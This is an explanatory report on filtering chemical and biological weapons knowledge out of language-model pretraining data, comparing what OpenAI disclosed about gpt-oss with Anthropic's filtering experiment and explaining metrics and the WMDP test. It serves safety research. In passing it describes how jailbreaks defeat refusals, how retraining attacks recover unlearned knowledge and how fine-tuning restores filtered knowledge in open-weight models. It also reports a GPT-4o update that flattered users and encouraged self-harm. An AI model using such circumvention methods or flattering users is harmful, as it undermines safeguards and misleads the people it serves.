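# What published studies of hazardous pretraining-data filtering disclose, and what outsiders can check

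## How a pretraining filter works and what a study can disclose about it

Pretraining-data filtering removes selected text from a language model's pretraining corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, papers, books and code, and picks up most of its factual knowledge. Developers commonly leave out duplicates, low-quality pages and adult sites. Some also remove text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so that the model never learns it.

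Most of the published evidence on CBRN filtering comes from three sources. OpenAI has made statements about gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The three sources differ widely in how much they disclose, and so in how much an outsider can check.

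### Why developers filter before training

A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. The usual methods are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Both start from a model that already has the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in the base model. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the safeguard. Researchers can test whether unlearning erased a set of facts by retraining the model on some of them and asking about the others. If the model then answers correctly, it never lost those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery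 rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods after retraining attacks. Even fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with harmless, unrelated text can undo unlearning.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot withdraw weights once they are public.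 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes careful selection of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

Although filtering is the hardest protection to strip out, it is not permanent, because someone with a collection of hazardous documents can fine-tune a filtered model on them or paste one into the prompt. The attacker must now supply the knowledge and cannot just reawaken it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, likewise describe filtering as more resistant to fine-tuning than unlearning after training. However, filtering requires a developer to commit early. Casper and colleagues point out that a bad filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean training again from scratch.

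### The steps of a filter

A filter is the whole procedure for deciding which documents, or parts of documents, to remove from the corpus before training. The corpus for most of pretraining is mainly web text. Many developers then add annealing, a short final stage on a smaller, higher-quality mix with a larger share of papers and worked questions. Technical biology makes up a much larger share of that mix than of ordinary web pages, so the same filter can remove very different shares of the web corpus and the annealing mix, and a developer may choose to filter them differently.

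Someone then has to define what the filter should remove. Much of what a weapons maker would want to know also appears in vaccine research, and there is no natural boundary between the two. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge into three bands: general biology, which is safe to keep; expert knowledge such as reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses); and direct weapons instructions, which are the real danger. They propose removing the middle band because a model without it should lack the groundwork for the instructions.

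To turn the definition into something a computer can apply, the developer collects examples labelled hazardous or harmless. Experts can sort papers by hand, or a language model can label web pages or write artificial examples. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers may miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or a news article. A filter trained on the same papers that a test's questions came from will also probably look more effective on that test than it would on hazardous text in general.

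Developers use the examples to build a blocklist, a classifier or both. A blocklist is a list of terms that flags documents for removal or closer review. It needs only a text search, which takes little computation, but it ignores context, and a report on a vaccine trial may share its vocabulary with a laboratory protocol for growing the virus. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. Running one over hundreds of millions of documents takes far more computation, so some developers run it only on documents the blocklist flags. The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

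Filters usually remove whole documents. Because a harmless document can contain a short hazardous passage, Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They blanked the tokens out in one version, and in the other left them visible to the model but did not train it to predict them.

Filtering leaves the model with less training text than an unfiltered one would have, and unless the developer makes up the difference, a drop in its scores could come from the shortage alone. To replace the missing text, the developer can draw more documents from a larger pool, repeat some of the remaining ones, or add documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared. Adding cleared documents maintains the proportion of science in the training data, which matters for keeping the model good at ordinary biology.

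The best way to measure a filter's effect after training is to compare the filtered model with a twin trained in the same way on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that keeping everything except the data identical permits a causal claim about filtering. Without a twin, a low biology score could equally reflect a small model, a short training run or a corpus with little science in it. The comparison also shows what knowledge the model lost that the developer wanted to keep. But training a twin doubles the cost of pretraining, which is a modest expense for a small experimental model and a very large one for a commercial flagship.

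### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 (1%) are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

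| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Kept | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 95%. Precision is 9,500 ÷ 59,000, or about 16%, and F1 is about 0.28. The filter discards 5.9% of the corpus, and about five in six of the discarded documents are harmless.

So the discarded fraction does not show how much hazardous text a corpus held. Suppose another corpus of the same size contained 60,000 hazardous documents, and a much more precise filter removed 57,000 of them along with 2,000 harmless ones. That filter would also discard 5.9% of the documents. A study also needs to state the unit, because a filter that mostly removes long scientific papers takes out a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

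Precision and F1 also depend on the collection the developer used to measure them. On a test set in which half the documents are hazardous, the first filter still catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, but its precision is now 95% and its F1 is 0.95. Developers often test classifiers on sets like this because hazardous documents are rare on the open web. A filter with a high F1 score on such a test may still wrongly discard a lot of text from the real corpus.

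A lower threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 on text they had held back from training. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a developer worried about weapons might reasonably accept a lower F1 for higher recall. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still filter effectively if the threshold is low enough and the model trains for long enough.

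A threshold can be interpreted only in relation to the classifier that produces the scores. Chen and colleagues report a threshold of 0.939 and O'Brien and colleagues report one of 0.0105, but these numbers alone do not show which filter was stricter, because one classifier may give a typical hazardous page a score of 0.99 and another may give the same page 0.02. Thresholds can be compared when the classifier is the same. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.5, the share of annealing documents removed fell from about 5% to about 2%.

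### WMDP and the reduction above chance

Researchers cannot publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they mostly use a public substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most for filtering. WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so a good result for a "CBRN filter" covers at most chemical and biological hazards.

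Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of making a weapon.

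Because each question has four options, random guessing scores 25%, and a fall from 45% to 35% is bigger than it looks. Chen and colleagues therefore measure accuracy from the guessing level upwards. They divide the filtered model's margin over chance by the margin of its unfiltered twin, and what is missing from 1 is the reduction above chance:

reduction above chance = (unfiltered accuracy − filtered accuracy) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance accuracy)

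For the fall from 45% to 35%, this gives 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, meaning that filtering removed half of the model's accuracy above chance. But for a weak model that starts near chance, even a small drop can give a large percentage. A fall of only two points, from 29% to 27%, also gives 50%. On a test of about 1,270 questions, a single accuracy figure in that range has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the two-point gap could easily be noise. A reduction above chance is therefore hard to interpret without the two raw accuracies.

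The 25% expected from random guessing is also an unreliable baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. They removed those questions, leaving a harder set of 868. On the full test, a model that knows no virology can use such shortcuts to score well above 25%. If both twins do this, the formula counts the extra points as knowledge that survived the filter, and so understates the effect of filtering.

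### What a study can disclose

Each step of the procedure gives a developer something to report or to hold back. Ten items cover them.

| Item | What a full disclosure contains |
|---|---|
| Sources | The corpora, their sizes, and the training stages that the filter covered |
| Target definition | What counted as hazardous, and which nearby knowledge the developer meant to keep |
| Labels | How many examples there were, and who or what labelled them |
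| Classifier | The blocklist or model, the order of stages, and precision and recall on a described test set |
| Threshold | The cut-off score and how the developer chose it |
| Discarded fraction | The share of documents or tokens removed at each stage |
| Replacement data | What filled the gap |
| Model size and training tokens | The scale at which the result holds |
| Evaluation | The tests, the raw scores, the margins of error, and whether there was an unfiltered twin |
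| Released files | Which weights, code, corpora, term lists and classifiers others can obtain |

Several of these details are of little use alone. Readers can't interpret a threshold without knowing the classifier, or the fraction of data discarded without knowing the filter's precision. Casper and colleagues note that filtering seems to have worked in some studies and failed in others, and that it is difficult to find out why when model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often omit how much data the filter removed.

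### Four ways to check a claim

The strongest check is to recompute a study's published numbers from its released files, which can show that a number is wrong. Anyone with the original corpus, the blocklist, the classifier, the threshold and enough computing power can rerun the filter and count what it removes. With a labelled test set, they can also recalculate precision and recall.

Outsiders need less to test a released model. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in a public collection of model tests from the UK AI Security Institute, provides code for running the WMDP questions on a model. If the model's weights are open, outsiders can also fine-tune it to see whether the missing knowledge returns. These tests show how the model behaves, but outsiders can't attribute that behaviour to filtering unless the developer has also released a matching model trained on unfiltered data.

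An outsider who has neither the files nor the model may still be able to repeat the experiment from its description, using other data and usually on a smaller scale. A successful repeat is good evidence that the method works, but a failed one is less conclusive because the corpus, the labels or some detail missing from the description may explain the difference. Tse and colleagues note that fully reproducing training requires the datasets and the training code as well as the weights.

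A reader has to take everything else on trust. A developer with a good record may deserve that trust, but the only evidence is then the developer's word. All four situations can occur within one study, so a reader has to ask which one applies to each claim. For example, a reader might download a model and confirm its WMDP score in an afternoon, but still have only the developer's word for what the filter removed.

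## OpenAI's statements about filtering gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Anyone can download and test the two models, but outsiders know about the pretraining-data filter only from a few sentences that OpenAI wrote. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains the fullest description. OpenAI trained the models on a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens", with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI writes that it screened this dataset for harmful content, particularly "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and that it did so with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model it released in 2024.

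In the card's only other sentence about the filter, in a chapter on severe risks, OpenAI writes that it removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN. OpenAI does not make clear in either sentence whether it filtered chemical, radiological and nuclear text as strictly as biology text, or which harmful data it left in.

OpenAI is far more exact about other parts of the models. The card gives the size of their vocabulary as 201,088 tokens and the training time of the larger model as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. But it gives the size of the dataset only as "trillions" of tokens, so even if OpenAI had published the number of tokens it removed, readers could not have calculated the fraction removed.

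This statement is weak evidence, but OpenAI probably did run some kind of filter over the data, because it said so in a formal document and employees who knew the claim was false could contradict it. The statement gives no reason to believe that the filter caught most of the hazardous text, or that the models know less about weapons as a result.

### The filters from GPT-4o

Readers have to rely on OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published a year before gpt-oss, for a description of the filters. OpenAI writes that it used its "Moderation API and safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, including child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. The Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to outside developers, checks content against a set of harmful categories. "Safety classifiers" could refer to almost any model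 that scores text for harm.

OpenAI does not say which of these tools it used to filter CBRN text, whether it also used a blocklist, or what made a document hazardous enough to remove.

OpenAI gives more detail elsewhere in the same card. It says that when people opted their images out of training, it made digital fingerprints of the images and used them to find and delete every copy. It also reports that its classifier for detecting when GPT-4o speaks in an unauthorised voice has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English. OpenAI gives no such figures for the CBRN filter.

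OpenAI writes in the GPT-4o card that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. It describes pretraining filters as "an additional layer of defense". This made sense for GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's own servers, where the company can monitor users and block dangerous answers. OpenAI cannot do either once someone has downloaded gpt-oss, so the GPT-4o filter matters much more there, yet OpenAI does not report strengthening it.

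The same filter may also perform differently on new data. GPT-4o's text and voice training data ran to October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a corpus that leans towards science. The hypothetical filter from the previous section had a precision of about 16% in a corpus where 1% of documents were hazardous. If 3% were hazardous, its precision would be about 37%, and it would discard 7.7% of all documents instead of 5.9%. The false alarm rate would probably change too, because harmless science papers resemble hazardous ones more than ordinary web pages do. So even if OpenAI had published the filter's error rates on GPT-4o's data, it would have needed to measure them again for gpt-oss.

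### The reduction in biology data

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI researchers, examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become if misused. It repeats the statement about the GPT-4o filters and adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, giving them about half the weight in training that they would otherwise have had. The model card doesn't mention this downsampling.

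Downsampling is much less precise than filtering. A filter selects documents by their content, whereas downsampling removes them at random from a whole dataset, so a paper on plant roots is as likely to be removed as a paper on how a virus spreads. Downsampling is also a poor way to remove a particular fact. If ten documents contain the fact and each has an even chance of staying in the corpus, the chance that all ten are removed is 1 in 1,024. A filter that catches 95% of such documents, with independent errors, would remove all ten about 60% of the time.

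OpenAI may not have removed any documents. Developers often train a model on their best datasets several times, and OpenAI could have halved the number of repeats while still training on every document. Wallace and colleagues do not specify which method OpenAI used, which datasets it reduced or how much text they contained.

### The comparison with o4-mini

The companion paper contains the only published measurement from OpenAI that bears on these choices about gpt-oss's data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that gets similar scores on general tests of reasoning. OpenAI had not downsampled biology data in the same way for o4-mini. If the cut had cost gpt-oss much knowledge, o4-mini should have done better on biology. (The printed sentence has the two models the other way round, but the argument works only in this direction.)

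Wallace and colleagues first trained o4-mini not to refuse dangerous questions, as they had done with gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. The two models then performed similarly on biology, and gpt-oss did about as well as expected from its general ability. Wallace and colleagues concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the known difference between the models is the downsampling, not the CBRN filter. In the caption to their chart, Wallace and colleagues say only that downsampling had no substantial effect. The comparison could test the filter only if OpenAI had left o4-mini's data unfiltered, which they do not claim. OpenAI had the GPT-4o filters well before it released o4-mini, and O'Brien and colleagues cite the system card for o3 and o4-mini among the documents in which developers mention filtering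 pretraining data for harmful content. OpenAI may well have used the same filter on both models, in which case we can't learn the filter's effect from their similar scores.

The comparison is weak evidence even about the effect of downsampling. Wallace and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI downsampled "several" biology datasets and in another that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related data as o4-mini. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because halving several datasets halves the total only if they held all the biology in the corpus, and ordinary web pages contain a lot of biology too. The difference in biology data between the models may have been much smaller than a factor of two, which would make similar scores unsurprising.

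The models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with biology data. OpenAI reports these scores in the model card:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, without web access) | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| HealthBench (realistic conversations about health) | 57.6% | 50.1% |

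gpt-oss and o4-mini perform similarly in science and mathematics, but o4-mini is better at factual recall and gpt-oss is better at conversations about health. OpenAI attributes the gap in factual recall to size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It does not explain the gap in health. If gpt-oss had more medical training at a later stage, that training could also have raised its biology scores and hidden a loss from downsampling. Comparing gpt-oss with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data would rule out such explanations.

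The choice of tests could also hide a loss. In most of OpenAI's biology tests, a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures or explain why an experiment failed, and a model that reasons well may manage this without having memorised much. For at least one of the tests in the model card, OpenAI also let both models search the web. A model with a search tool can look up a fact it never learned, so if the models could search in the o4-mini comparison too, the scores would be weak evidence about their training data. None of the five biology tests in the card is WMDP, so readers cannot compare the results with those of other filtering studies.

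OpenAI found that, of the risk areas it tested, gpt-oss-120b was most capable in biology. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, nobody can tell how much more capable it would have been without the filter, so this result doesn't show that the filter failed.

Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more tentatively, that if having less biology data did gpt-oss no harm, an attacker might gain little by training it on more. That is reasonable for biology in general, but it may not hold for the documents that the CBRN filter removed, since OpenAI selected them for being dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that putting the removed documents back might make the model more capable, but they do not report trying it. Their mention of removed documents also suggests that OpenAI removed whole documents and not just passages within them.

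To separate the effects of the two measures, OpenAI would need to train four versions of a model: one with both the filter and the downsampling, one with only the filter, one with only the downsampling, and one with neither. To test the filter alone, it would need only one extra model, with the same downsampling but no filter. This could be an unfiltered version of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI says took a little over a tenth of the computing time of gpt-oss-120b. Training it would have taken a little over 210,000 H100-hours. OpenAI has not reported training such a model.

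### What is missing

Set against the ten items of a full disclosure, OpenAI's published account of gpt-oss has these gaps:

| Item | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Sources | "Trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge; no list of corpora |
| Target definition | Harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge"; no definition of either |
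| Labels | Nothing |
| Classifier | The names of two kinds of tool, in the GPT-4o card; no model type, order of stages or error rates |
| Threshold | Nothing |
| Discarded fraction | Nothing for the filter; a factor of about two for several downsampled biology datasets |
| Replacement data | Nothing |
| Model size and training tokens | 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters; no exact number of tokens |
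| Evaluation | The comparison with o4-mini; no unfiltered twin |
| Released files | The weights of both models and the tokenizer; no corpus, term list, classifier or filtering code |

Very different filters would fit this description. OpenAI might have removed only explicit instructions for making weapons, which are rare, or most of advanced virology. Knowing the fraction of data it discarded would help distinguish between these possibilities. That fraction can vary widely even within one study: O'Brien and colleagues removed 0.94% of their pretraining documents with their most lenient filter and 8.42% with their strictest. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its figure was closer to 0.94% or 8.42%, or outside that range.

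OpenAI asked the AI evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it had tested gpt-oss for misuse. According to OpenAI, they received an early draft of the companion paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data and the evaluations. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the recommendations described in the card concerns the pretraining filter. A review like this lets outsiders examine sensitive material without the developer publishing it, but OpenAI does not report one for the filter.

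### Statements about other models

Other developers also give few details about their filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited six documents in which developers mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content: Google's technical report on Gemma 3, Meta's announcement of Llama 4, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and three OpenAI documents, including the gpt-oss card. They concluded that none of the six gave precise details of what data the developer had filtered, how it had filtered it, how much it had removed or how it had judged the result.

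Later statements are no more precise. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out two days after gpt-oss, again names the Moderation API and safety classifiers in its section on training data, but its only example of harmful content is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor. The section doesn't mention CBRN, which OpenAI had listed for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have dropped the CBRN filter, or it may have kept the filter and chosen a different example. The difference matters more for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

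For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI filled in a public summary of the training data under the European Union's AI Act. It ticked a box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is slightly more informative than the "trillions" in the gpt-oss card. It also described the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which could apply to almost any commercial model. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI credits improvements in Astra's alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data". This is not evidence of a CBRN filter, because alignment here refers to how the model behaves, not what it knows about weapons.

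Anthropic is equally brief about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in 2026. It says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Classification might mean sorting pages by hazard, but it could just as well mean sorting them by quality or language. Anthropic adds safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity to Fable 5, the version for general use. Those safeguards cannot depend on a difference in pretraining data, because the two models have the same weights and the same pretraining data.

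A fully open model may be the best place to look for a documented CBRN filter. Apertus 1.5, developed by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the national supercomputing centre CSCS, comes with its weights, training code and a public list of datasets. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of each text source at every stage of pretraining. It also reports how much data is removed by a rule that respects website owners' opt-outs from data collection. The rule removes about 2% of a large collection of web pages with images, while a stricter alternative would have removed about 96%.

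Xu and colleagues describe text filters for Apertus that remove personal information and toxic language, but they describe no CBRN filter for its pretraining data. Weapons do come up in the team's manual tests before release. Apertus therefore does not show how a developer might document a CBRN filter, but outsiders can search its training data for hazardous text, which they cannot do with gpt-oss.

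The Apertus report also shows how an honest statement about training data can be wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a first training run of their smaller model that left out the English high-quality web text, the mathematics and the code. The files were spread across several people's personal directories with no complete list, and the launch scripts found only some of them. The model's text abilities declined, and the team abandoned the run and started again. If a CBRN filter skipped part of a corpus in the same way, scores on ordinary tests would probably not fall, and the developer might never notice. A developer that measures how much data the filter removes, or trains an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, is more likely to catch such a mistake.

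O'Brien and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to these newer statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The factor of two in the gpt-oss companion paper is a partial exception, but it describes the downsampling, not the filter. Developers have given more detail in research papers than in release documents. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, named the classifiers they tried on CBRN text and reported an F1 score for each. However, they used the filter on models trained for their experiment, and Anthropic's sentence about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not make clear whether the company used a similar filter for those models.

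## Anthropic's 2025 experiment on undisclosed data

Chen and colleagues published their report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on August 19, 2025. They removed CBRN text from a pretraining corpus, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP was about a third lower, and it did not do significantly worse on tests of harmless abilities. This is much better evidence of what filtering does than OpenAI has offered for gpt-oss, because the comparison isolates the filter's effect. But Anthropic kept the corpus, the classifiers and the models private, so outsiders can check the report's reasoning and arithmetic but not its measurements.

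### How the experiment worked

Chen and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so the filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one. They do not say how long an example is. If each example is a fixed length of text, as is common in pretraining, both models were trained on the same amount. If each is a whole document, and the filter mostly removed long scientific papers, the filtered model was trained on less text. They also do not say whether the replacement text contained as much science as the text it replaced.

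The experiment involved many more than two models. Chen and colleagues plotted results at several thresholds for each of three filters. Each threshold produces a different dataset, so each point plotted presumably needed its own pretraining run. Those runs would have been very expensive with flagship models, and the headline result comes from a model they describe only as "medium" in size.

### The classifiers

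Chen and colleagues write that they tried six methods of detecting CBRN text. Their list has five numbered entries, two of which come in two versions, making seven:

| Method | How it scores a document | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Checks the document against written rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
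| Prompted constitutional classifier, version 2 | Does the same with rules about a different aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares an ordinary model's predictions with those of a model trained on harmful text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes a similar comparison, using a model with harmful text in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Adds up evidence from words and pairs of words | A very simple model, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small one |
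| Named-entity matching | Measures how densely listed terms occur | None; this is the cheapest method |

Chen and colleagues may have counted six methods rather than seven because they treated both prompted constitutional classifiers as one method, since they introduce version 2 as a further test of the same idea. Or they may have left out named-entity matching, the only method for which they did not calculate an F1 score. They do not say which, and the choice does not affect the results.

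A constitution, in Anthropic's usage, is a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is given such rules along with a document and classifies whether the document breaks them.

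Chen and colleagues do not say how many examples they used to train the fine-tuned classifier or how they labelled them. They refer readers to an earlier Anthropic paper on similar classifiers that guard conversations with Claude, so they may have made their examples in much the same way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built those conversation classifiers. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but relevant to weapons, then generated artificial prompts and answers in each category and trained the classifiers on them. A classifier that learned from conversations might perform poorly on the papers, forum posts and scanned books in a pretraining corpus.

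Holdout loss needs no written rules. Chen and colleagues made a "canary model" that specialises in harmful CBRN text and compared its perplexity on each document with that of an ordinary model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values mean better predictions. Suppose the ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on both a bread recipe and a page about toxins. If the canary's perplexity is 19.8 on the recipe and 12 on the toxins page, its specialisation helped mainly with the toxins page, which is probably hazardous. However, the canary might also do well on a harmless laboratory protocol because it was trained on many protocols.

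They built one version of the canary by training a base model further on harmful documents, and the other by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals.

FastText treats a document as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It can learn that "nerve agent" is more suspicious than "nerve" and "agent" in different paragraphs, but it captures little of a sentence's meaning. Named-entity matching scores a document by the density of blocklisted names, so a long history of chemical warfare that names a substance three times scores lower than a short page that names it just as often. Chen and colleagues designed the method to catch only some kinds of harm, so they gave it no F1 score.

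### The test on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents with which to calculate F1, so they generated some. They asked a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer questions from WMDP and labelled the answers harmful. For harmless documents, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects.

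The prompted constitutional classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96. The fine-tuned one came second with 0.94, despite using a much smaller model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier.

These high scores came from an easy test. Every document was a model's answer to an exam question, and the harmless ones dealt with ordinary science. A real corpus contains vaccine trials, patents, news reports and old textbooks, and documents that share vocabulary with weapons research are difficult to classify. The prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may also have had an advantage because versions of the same model wrote the text it classified.

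Chen and colleagues do not say what proportion of the test documents were harmful, which makes the F1 scores harder to interpret. If half were harmful, an F1 of 0.94 could mean a precision of only about 14% in a corpus where 1% of documents are hazardous. The threshold Chen and colleagues eventually chose could have produced quite different error rates.

Anthropic's researchers made one check on real text, by reading samples of the documents their classifiers had flagged. The samples matched the kind of CBRN information they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about precision, though they do not report how many documents they read or how many mistakes they found. Reading flagged documents cannot show how many hazardous ones the classifiers missed.

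### The failure of the two-step filter

Chen and colleagues next compared three filters by pretraining models on the filtered data. One used the fine-tuned classifier alone. Another added named-entity matching in parallel, to flag documents the classifier missed. The matching did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names.

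The remaining filter ran the fine-tuned classifier first and then the prompted classifier. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had the highest F1 and should have made the filter more accurate.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a classifier that does well on synthetic documents may do badly on the corpus. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to express in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

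Both reasons are plausible, and the order of the steps would make either problem worse. The prompted classifier took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so it presumably rechecked only the documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Rechecking can't catch hazardous documents that the fine-tuned classifier missed, and it may clear some that were correctly flagged. Suppose the fine-tuned classifier flags 9,500 of 10,000 hazardous documents, and the prompted classifier clears 60% of those because they look nothing like exam answers. The two-step filter then removes 3,800 hazardous documents and leaves 6,200 in the corpus.

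Missed documents would explain why the filter had a weak effect, but not why WMDP scores rose. The rise may be noise. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for the accuracies behind their headline result. If the same error applies here, two models with identical knowledge could easily differ by 6% or 7% in their margins above chance. The safest reading is that the two-step filter had no detectable effect on the models' knowledge of weapons.

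This result seriously weakens F1 as a published measure of quality. Both classifiers scored above 0.9, and the one with the slightly higher score was the wrong choice. Had Anthropic published only the F1 scores, readers would have expected the prompted classifier to improve the filter. A developer could truthfully advertise "a classifier with an F1 of 0.96" as part of a filter that had no measurable effect. The score would be more useful if the developer calculated it on a labelled sample of the actual corpus, at the threshold used for filtering, and stated how much of the sample was hazardous.

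### The repeated use of WMDP

Chen and colleagues judged the classifiers partly on whether they flagged answers to WMDP questions, and then judged the filtered models on whether they could still answer WMDP questions. They used MMLU in the same two ways for harmless science. A classifier that recognises the subjects WMDP covers could therefore produce good results on both tests while missing hazardous knowledge that WMDP does not cover.

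The overlap would be more worrying if the fine-tuned classifier's training examples also included answers to WMDP questions. Chen and colleagues do not describe those examples in enough detail to rule this out.

The overlap also makes the two-step filter's failure more surprising. The synthetic documents came from the same questions later used to measure the result, so F1 should have predicted that result better than usual. If the better filter still couldn't be identified from F1, the score would probably be even less reliable for predicting results on a test built from different questions.

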